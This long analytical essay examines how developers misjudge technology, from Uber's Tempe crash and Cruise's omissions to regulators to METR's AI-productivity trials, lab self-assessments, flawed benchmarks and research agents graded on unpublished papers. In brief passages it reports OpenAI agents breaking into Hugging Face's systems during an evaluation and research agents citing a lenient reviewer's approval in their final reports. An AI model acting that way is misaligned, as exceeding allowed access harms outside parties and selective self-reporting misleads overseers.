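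Nobody had the sole job of noticing such gaps. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled the safety manager's duties as well as his own, though he had no experience in safety management.

The crash also illustrates how a target can replace the goal it was meant to measure. The operator in the car had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, which Uber based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road. On the night of the crash, her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. A camera recorded her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had examined the recordings before the crash.

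Mileage may have become a target of this kind too. According to Fortune (2017), Uber's test cars drove 5,000 miles a week in early February 2017 and just over 20,000 in early March. That autumn Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking easier. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. But it didn't find that managers had come to value miles above safety, so that remains an interpretation.

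### How failures become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. Engineers saw damage that their own rules didn't allow, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and over several flights the engineers came to regard the damage as acceptable.

The same thing could easily have happened in Tempe. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Suppose that one trip in every 1,000 includes a situation where only an attentive operator can prevent a crash. An operator who never looked at the road would then have a 93% chance of completing 73 trips without a crash, and each trip would make the habit seem safer.

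Better software makes it harder for operators to stay attentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. If a car needs help only once every thousand miles, its operator goes hours without having to intervene, and her attention is more likely to lapse than if it needed help every mile.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But managers checked the recordings infrequently, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation, so they couldn't have known how common phone use was. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

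### Bad news on its way up

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a system will be ready by December. Her team leader thinks she is a little pessimistic and reports 40%. His manager and then the director each add another ten points, so the chief executive hears 60%. Each change was small, and each person may have made it sincerely.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. These figures show that managers were more confident in the shuttle than engineers were, but not why. Managers may have softened what engineers told them, or never asked.

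At least one clear warning reached executives at Uber. Five days before the crash in Tempe, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, emailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that operators were badly trained and sometimes kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. He sent 890 words to seven people, which suggests that the ordinary channels had failed him, but this is a guess. Uber also had little time to act on the email before the crash.

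Even without being falsified, Uber's crash records could have led managers to overrate the company's self-driving cars. The records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode over the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of these, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, so a manager could conclude that other people were driving carelessly. But 25 of the 33 were rear-end collisions, which a car can help to cause by braking when the driver behind doesn't expect it.

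### Money already spent

In 2020 another manager wrote directly to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. He said the self-driving unit had "simply failed to evolve and produce meaningful progress", according to Slashdot's *How Uber Wasted $2.5 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*, which summarises another report from The Information. After five years and about $2.5 billion, the car couldn't drive more than half a mile without a problem.

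People commit the sunk cost fallacy when they continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. Suppose a company has spent $2.5 billion on a car and needs another $1 billion to finish it. If the car works, the company will own a business worth $5 billion. With a 30% chance of success, the expected payoff is $1.5 billion, which is more than the remaining $1 billion cost, so the company should continue. With a 10% chance, the expected payoff is only $0.5 billion, so it should stop. The $2.5 billion already spent makes no difference to either decision.

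Uber's spending rose as the project went on. Bratic's figure for the whole programme was $20 million a month, while $2.5 billion over five years averages about $42 million a month. Managers who couldn't bear to write off their investment might have increased spending this way, but so might managers who thought success was close. Uber sold the unit within months of the 2020 email. No public document shows executives citing the money already spent as a reason to continue, so the evidence for this mechanism at Uber is weak.

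### What Cruise left unsaid

Senior staff can also know bad news and fail to tell outsiders. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. GM suspended Cruise after the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response for both companies and reported its findings in January 2024.

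Cruise employees knew that one of the company's robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian when they met regulators the next day. They planned to show a video of the dragging rather than describe it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and the employees still didn't mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

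The firm was working for the companies it was investigating, so its conclusion about intent deserves some caution. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation. The case is better evidence of how a company treats its critics than of what its engineers believed about the car.

### Belief inside AI laboratories

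The evidence about AI laboratories is thinner, because it comes mostly from journalists' interviews rather than from investigators who could demand records. In 2020 the journalist Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had written its charter, which commits it to making AGI benefit everyone, into its standards for setting pay. Employees at one level had to "understand and internalize" it. In 2023 she and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had led staff in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party.

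The pay standards are stronger evidence than the party chant, which may have been partly a joke, because the standards gave employees a reason to adopt the company's outlook. But the charter sets no date for AGI, so an employee could internalise it and still think AGI is 30 years away.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, argue that many researchers in deep learning (the training of large neural networks on examples) sincerely believe their overconfident predictions. They attribute this partly to the decades these researchers spent hearing that neural networks couldn't do one thing or another, before proving the sceptics wrong. When somebody now tells them that no program can accurately predict who will commit a crime, they tend to assume that person is another uninformed outsider. Narayanan and Kapoor think this history has created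 an "us-versus-them mentality".

They also blame the belief that the same methods will solve any problem if developers collect enough examples. A photo of a cat contains what a program needs to recognise the cat, but a person's file may not contain what determines whether he will commit a crime next year, because much of that hasn't happened yet. A researcher who treats these as the same kind of problem will expect success at recognising cats to carry over to predicting crime.

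This also helps to explain why technologists misjudge professions they don't know. Researchers who see doctors mainly as people who label medical images will underestimate how much of a doctor's work remains when a program can label the images. Many researchers also learned their trade working on advertising and recommendation systems, where mistakes do little harm, and became used to calling a problem solved once a program scored well on a benchmark.

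This account is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the culture by two critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, who did not survey researchers. They later added a note acknowledging that one of their paragraphs had oversimplified what researchers believe about prediction.

### The case for conviction

People who believed in scaling, the idea that larger networks trained on more data would keep gaining abilities, can fairly answer such critics that many experts derided the idea and it has largely proved right. A committed believer could easily have done better than Steinhardt's forecasters, who badly underestimated progress in competition mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the view that AGI needs only more hardware as an example of hype and decline to argue with it, which now looks too dismissive. But the believers weren't completely right, since developers have also needed new methods,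 such as training models to reason through a problem before answering.

A belief can turn out to be true without having been reasonable at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people defend the low interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s as prudent given the evidence then available. Suppose ten groups of researchers each persist with an idea that others mock, and one idea works. The successful group grows and remembers that the sceptics were wrong, while the other nine break up. Anyone who learns about scepticism from the remaining group will conclude that sceptics are nearly always wrong.

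Ambitious projects may also need people who believe in them. Waymo's first commercial service came nine years after Google's engineers began work. Pinker argues that people can back an unlikely project while judging its odds accurately. That seems right for a founder who will own much of the company if it succeeds, but it is less convincing for hundreds of employees who could have left for safer jobs during those nine years.

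Someone can believe that a driverless car will eventually work without believing that it will work next year or that the current version is safe. Uber was still trying to build a driverless car when it resumed testing in December 2018, but it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, and had changed its software to allow for jaywalkers. It also set up an independent safety department under people with more than 20 years' experience.

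## How well do developers judge the systems they use and build today?

Uber's managers depended on other people's accounts of the car. Programmers who write code with AI are better placed to judge it, because they see everything it produces and know how long their work usually takes. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial comparing programmers' beliefs about AI with their actual working times. The programmers took longer when they used AI but believed it had saved them time.

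### A trial with experienced programmers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed, at about two hours each,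 and recorded their own times.

Setting the list of tasks in advance avoids a problem with many other studies, which measure productivity by counting lines of code or completed changes. Programmers using AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one job into several changes, and so appear more productive without finishing the work sooner.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
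| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they thought they had needed 80, but they had needed 119. The confidence interval for the change in completion time runs from +2% to +39%, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. Even at the lower end, the developers' later estimate would be off by 22 percentage points.

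The outside experts made less accurate forecasts than the developers, although METR had described the projects to them in detail and offered to pay them for accuracy. Most could earn up to $50, and the rest up to $100.

### Why didn't the developers notice?

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could generally tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

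Each developer completed only about 15 tasks, and never did the same task both with and without AI. Tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so nobody could reliably have noticed a 19% difference from their own records. That gave them reason to be unsure, but it doesn't explain why they believed in a 20% time saving. If they had been guessing without bias, their errors should have roughly cancelled out, but their average estimate was 39 points too favourable.

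The developers may have mistaken ease for speed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking what the AI had produced, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said the work took less effort, and an hour of checking someone else's code may feel shorter than an hour of writing it. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers had knowingly given up speed for comfort and found the evidence unclear, but a developer who had knowingly made that trade would not have reported saving time.

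The developers' mistake can be explained without a motive. They had no AI product to sell and earned the same hourly rate in either case, so the mistake looks more like honest error than self-deception in Mele's sense, though people who enjoy a tool may also want it to work.

The misjudgment probably also caused some of the slowdown. Developers could choose not to use the AI, so anyone who cared only about speed and judged perfectly would have used it only where it saved time, and could not have been slower on average. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: overoptimism, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's poor reliability, and its lack of information about unwritten conventions. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code it generated.

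Several of these causes are specific to experts working on large, old projects. In a 2024 trial at Google, 96 engineers were given a complex task, and AI made them about 21% faster, although the confidence interval was wide (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). So even in early 2025, METR's result was not evidence that AI slowed programmers down in general.

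### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that these returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

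Both intervals include zero, so neither result is firm evidence that AI saved time. But METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the trial missed much of the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

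This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI cuts seven of them from ten hours each to nine and the other three from 20 hours each to two. If she submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. AI would have cut her work on all ten from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47%.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some people who would otherwise have tolerated working without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Time had also become harder to measure, because developers could start an AI agent and do something else while it ran. If a developer spends 30 minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for an hour, she could count the task as taking either 30 minutes or 90.

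The argument from selection assumes that developers know roughly which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, and the developer who expected to need 20 hours without AI never did those jobs that way to check. But it would be strange to mistake a slowdown for a tenfold gain, and the returning developers' measured times had moved in the same direction as their opinions. AI probably now saves such developers time, but nobody knows how much.

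The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore over. The finding about self-reports has held up better, because it concerns people's judgment rather than a particular version of Claude. METR still warns that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. But its update doesn't report the second group's average estimate, so we can't tell whether developers have become better judges with practice.

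### Asking the staff

AI companies often ask their own employees how much AI helps them. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. The questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, gave them one option for getting less done than before, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done, ranging from "0-20% more" to over 100%. An employee who had no idea how much their output had changed and chose an option near the middle would have reported a gain of 20% to 60%.

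Getting more done is also different from saving time. Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave to Claude Code, its programming tool, were small fixes that people would normally put off. Someone who makes ten such fixes has done more work, though perhaps not much important work.

Later estimates were higher. gentic.news, a secondary source, reports that Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and that the median respondent put their output with Claude Mythos Preview at about four times what it would otherwise be. The company's own Risk Report in August was more modest, describing its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

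Both statements could be true. Suppose researchers spend 60% of a project writing code and 40% deciding what to do and waiting for experiments to run. If they write code four times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 55% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Or the staff may have overestimated, as METR's developers did. Only a controlled trial among the staff could distinguish between the two explanations.

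A question can also lead employees to underrate a system. In an earlier Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

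METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1% or 45%. Anthropic also told employees in the questionnaire that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and labelled the key table as covering abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. After Anthropic contacted them, four chose the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly.

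METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Citing its own trial, it also doubted that employees could give calibrated answers at all about AI's effect on their work. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, such as METR's tests of the model and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing this criticism but allowed it.

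Underrating a system can be as serious as overrating it. In 2026, several laboratories were surprised by what their agents did outside test environments.

### How laboratories measure their own progress

Companies have begun to supplement such surveys with records of what their agents do. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had succeeded. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

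By OpenAI's account, this forecast came true by its stated date, which is rare among AI companies' forecasts. But OpenAI set the target, chose the measurements and judged the result. Its definition also doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have.

Over the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of such tasks, and people intervene in half of the successes. If the agents would have failed without each of those interventions, their success rate without help is 40%. It is higher if people sometimes intervened only because the researcher had changed their mind.

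An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out can make the success rate look higher or lower than it is. If agents clearly succeed at 50 of 100 tasks, clearly fail at 10, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 40, the published rate would be 83%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours an agent spends on a hopeless approach add as much to the total as eight hours spent solving the problem. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as quickly as its numbers suggest.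 Its researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, for example, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025.

Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development comes from a six-level scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the lowest level means no AI involvement and the highest means that AI works without any human in the loop. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it does large parts of the task under close direction. Together these two levels cover more than 90% of the work, and Claude is not fully autonomous in any of it.

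The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and called the result a first attempt. Anthropic applied the scale by having Claude models rate records of the company's work, including Slack messages. Employees wrote many of these messages, so their impressions of how much Claude had done could affect the ratings even though nobody surveyed them. Close direction is also hard to distinguish from supervision. If Claude clearly led 10 tasks out of 100 and another 30 were borderline, a strict rater would report 10% and a generous one 40%.

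The trend is more informative than the level if the rater and the rules stay the same. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, according to Mint, or 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Generous rating could explain part of the 26%, but it could explain the rise only if the rating became far more generous within half a year.

### Giving agents a whole research project

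Outside researchers Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent worked on one question and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and more computing power for experiments. The agents couldn't look up the answers because neither paper was public. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's attempt on the conference's six-point scale.

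One paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help: they reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early ideas resembled the original authors' ideas. But within ten hours both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas because of small tests that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

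The agents also had feedback that should have stopped them. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished text, rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added caveats but did not change their approach. One outside reviewing tool, more lenient than the others, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues do not conclude that the stricter AI reviewers are good judges, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

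Twelve of the collaborators recorded predictions before the experiment, and they were about right on the research. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, which fits the outcome, and ten of them correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would have avoided. But they were much too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and the agents resolved every error except one.

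The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The team also included the critics Narayanan and Kapoor. These biases probably didn't decide the result, because the AI reviewers had rejected the papers too. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. But two papers are a small sample, and laboratories have released stronger models since.

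Submitting AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers gives developers more room to mislead themselves and others, even though it seems fairer. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in. In 2025, Sakana, a Japanese AI company, submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Conference decisions also depend heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

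These rejections are consistent with OpenAI's claim about its research intern, which covers well-defined tasks, but they show why success at such tasks is weak evidence of the ability to do research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. A system that reproduces a paper starts with the paper's code and data and a known result to aim for, whereas a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and when to give up on an idea.

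According to gentic.news, Anthropic has also tested judgment more directly, by comparing Claude's choice of the next step in a research session with the human researcher's. Its best model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. The result is impressive, but a project can go wrong even if most of its steps are sensible. Many of the experiments in the rejected papers were reasonable responses to the previous experiment, but continued in a direction the agents should have abandoned.

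How much this matters for AI progress depends on how much of a laboratory's work is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from raising scores that a computer can check, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they never write a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

### When the score is wrong

Automatically graded tests also have problems. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known test of AI programming. It gives a system the code of a real project and a description of a bug, then runs tests to check whether the system fixed it. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in 2024, after having programmers screen out unsuitable problems.

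In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder report that the company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that wasn't in the problem description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

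Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while remembered answers make it look better. The faulty problems the audit found make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could still score as little as 84%. A developer whose model rose from 84% to 90% would naturally think it had become a better programmer. But on the faulty problems, a model that remembers the original solution has an advantage over one that merely writes a correct solution. The benchmark would therefore have been most misleading when scores were highest, which was also when developers were using small differences in score to claim the lead.

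A sound test can also give the same model very different scores. GPT-6 Astra scored about 63% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in the standard set-up, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it scored 99.9% in a second set-up, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text and other information it can draw on at any moment. The context grows during a long puzzle, and something has to determine which parts remain available, because a model that loses track of a rule it worked out an hour earlier has to discover it again.

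OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web replied in the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness being the software around a model. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness and 37 points lower in the standard set-up. Both scores are real. Someone choosing between two companies' models needs the standard score, because it comes from testing both models the same way. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do for a customer might reasonably prefer the higher score, if the customer gets the same features. It would be a mistake to compare Astra's 99.9% with a rival's standard score, or to treat the gap between Astra's two scores as progress over time.

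The higher score is weaker evidence of general competence if developers designed the added features for this kind of puzzle. Software that helps with any long task is part of a generally competent system, just as a notebook is part of how a person works. Even a score achieved without puzzle-specific help would be limited evidence, because solving unfamiliar puzzles is a small part of what people do.

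The ARC Prize Foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, disputed that Astra was AGI in an article that the Spanish newspaper Expansión headlined *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). In an account of its research published three days after Astra's release began, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which supports the doubters.

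## Does the experience of self-driving cars carry over to language models?

Self-driving cars did well in demonstrations for decades before the public could hail one. Some people who followed that industry expect language models to take a similarly long time to become dependable workers. Others think the delay had causes specific to driving.

### The argument for a long wait

In 2019 Brooks argued that driverless cars should come before human-level AI, because a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive, but a machine doesn't need general intelligence to drive. If Urmson was right about driverless cars, human-level AI was at least 30 to 50 years away, and Brooks thought it was much further. When the writer Martin Ford asked 18 experts for a date, their average answer was 2099. Brooks had answered 2200, and later wished he had said 2300.

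This argument works only if general intelligence has to include driving. A blind person can't drive but may be an excellent lawyer, and a machine might do most office work while driving badly. Moravec's paradox makes it plausible that machines would learn office work before driving. Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis, thinks driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. Urmson's date depended on how quickly companies could build cars and get them approved, as well as on what the software could do.

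In January 2025, the journalist Timothy Lee wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* that the AI industry felt "a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018". In 2018 he had believed that driverless cars were on the verge of large-scale commercial use, and Waymo's plan to buy up to 62,000 minivans had excited him.

Similar excitement about self-driving cars and language models is weak evidence that AI developers are overconfident, because people also get excited about technologies that arrive on time. AI companies already had many paying customers in January 2025, while hardly anyone could buy a driverless ride in 2018. The comparison also doesn't predict failure. By 2026, Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, and a similar delay for language models would last only until 2033.

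Karpathy has the most direct experience of both fields. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years to build AI agents that could work like an employee or an intern. He said that agents couldn't yet remember what someone had told them, for example, or use a computer well. He said many of his intuitions came from his five years working on self-driving cars, where each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, took about the same amount of work.

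He had also seen people start too early at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, years before language models were good enough to build it on. But he didn't calculate his ten-year estimate. He said the problems seemed solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

### Have they changed their minds?

The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted Brooks comparing the hubris about ChatGPT to the earlier hubris about self-driving cars. In January 2026 he called the current hype the craziest he had seen in fifty years in the field. He accepted that coding assistants had made real progress but considered them a narrow use. In July he kept his forecast that no robot would seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

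It is unclear whether Lee would still make his comparison. In June 2026 his newsletter, Understanding AI, shared an essay titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", but he may not agree with it.

Karpathy quickly changed his mind about coding agents. He had told Patel that agents "just don't work" as employees. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he now thinks they became reliable in December 2025, two months after that interview. He said an agent had built a video analysis tool in 30 minutes, and that the same job would have taken a weekend three months earlier. In March 2026 he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December, according to Mint's *OpenAI co-founder says he is in a ‘state of psychosis’*.

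Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls this a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his view of programming, but he didn't give a new date for AGI in any of these remarks. An agent can be a good programmer and still lack much of what he wanted from an employee. His video tool was one success at a task he chose, and METR's first trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Still, he had predicted slow progress based on his experience with self-driving cars, and agents improved at programming much sooner than he expected.

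### Why language models could spread faster

Most mistakes in software do little damage and can be undone, whereas a car can't undo a turn into a cyclist's path. A programmer can run new code before anyone relies on it and restore the old version if it fails.

Brooks gives an example of this, although he uses it to show that language models are unreliable. He once asked ChatGPT how to adapt a program to Apple's new chips, and it invented several functions that didn't exist. When he tried to use them, his software tools reported that they were missing. The mistake wasted his time but never reached a customer.

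Karpathy replies that some software mistakes are as serious as crashes, such as a security flaw that exposes millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel suggests that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. An agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make mistakes more often, because it does seven years' worth of coding much faster than a person. Agents' mistakes can also affect systems outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

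Language models are easier to deploy than cars. Once a developer has improved a model, it can offer the new version to all its customers without building vehicles or asking cities for permits. Karpathy conceded that working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with anything physical. But he expects AI to meet other obstacles that driverless cars have met, including the law, insurance and public hostility. (Protesters have stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them.)

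One language model can also improve at many tasks at once. Patel pointed out that car developers spent years on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have to some degree. Taking AI into a new profession might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the models still had many gaps.

The evidence is mixed. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, people in the industry hoped that training models on mathematics and programming would also make them better at messier work, but their excitement faded during 2025. Models are easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also the tasks where users can most easily catch mistakes. Progress may therefore be slowest on tasks where mistakes are hardest to notice.

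Christiano concluded that people were reading too much into one example. He argued that driving depends unusually heavily on never making a mistake in rare moments, while engineers can test their work and think it over. He learned that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is bigger than it looks from outside. But the experience changed his forecasts only slightly, and in 2023 he still put the chance of AI transforming the world by July 2033 at about 30%.

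A small change in a forecast can be reasonable after a single miss. Suppose a forecaster thinks two rules of thumb are equally likely to be right. One gives a new technology a 60% chance of arriving on time, and the other gives it 10%. Her overall forecast is 35%. If the technology is late, Bayes' rule raises her confidence in the pessimistic rule from 50% to 69%, and her forecast for the next similar technology falls to 25%. If she thinks the next technology is only loosely similar, her forecast should fall less.

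### What the time horizons show

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only about three hours at 80%.

Whether an agent with an 80% success rate is useful depends on how easily somebody can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and the person redoes the task whenever the agent has failed. She then spends an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 hours per task instead of 3. If checking takes as long as doing the task, she spends an average of 3.6 hours and would be better off without the agent, but if she doesn't check, one result in five is wrong.

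The 16-hour figure is uncertain because METR has too few tasks that long. If an agent succeeded at five of ten very long tasks, its true success rate could easily be from about 20% to 80%. METR therefore considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and gives only a lower bound for this model.

A 99% horizon would be even harder to measure. By the rule of three, an agent would need about 300 successes in a row to show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults, since one faulty task in a hundred would make a flawless agent look 99% reliable.

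We can make a rough guess from the curve METR fits to its results, on which halving the length of a task always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at three hours, which is about 2.4 halvings. Reaching 99 to 1 would take about eight halvings:

16 hours ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 4 minutes

If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours, the same method would give less than a minute. These numbers are too uncertain to rely on, but they suggest that an agent that often completes two days' work may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person minutes.

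The same curve can be used to estimate how long Karpathy's march of nines would take for language models. Each further nine of reliability multiplies the odds of success by about ten, which requires the time horizon to double about four times. Suppose horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape. Each nine would then take about 16 months, compared with 20 to 30 months at Tesla if Karpathy's team got through two or three in five years. Going from 80% to 99.9% on three-hour tasks would take a little over three years. That is much faster than progress in driverless cars, but slower than developers would expect if they thought a system at 80% was nearly finished.

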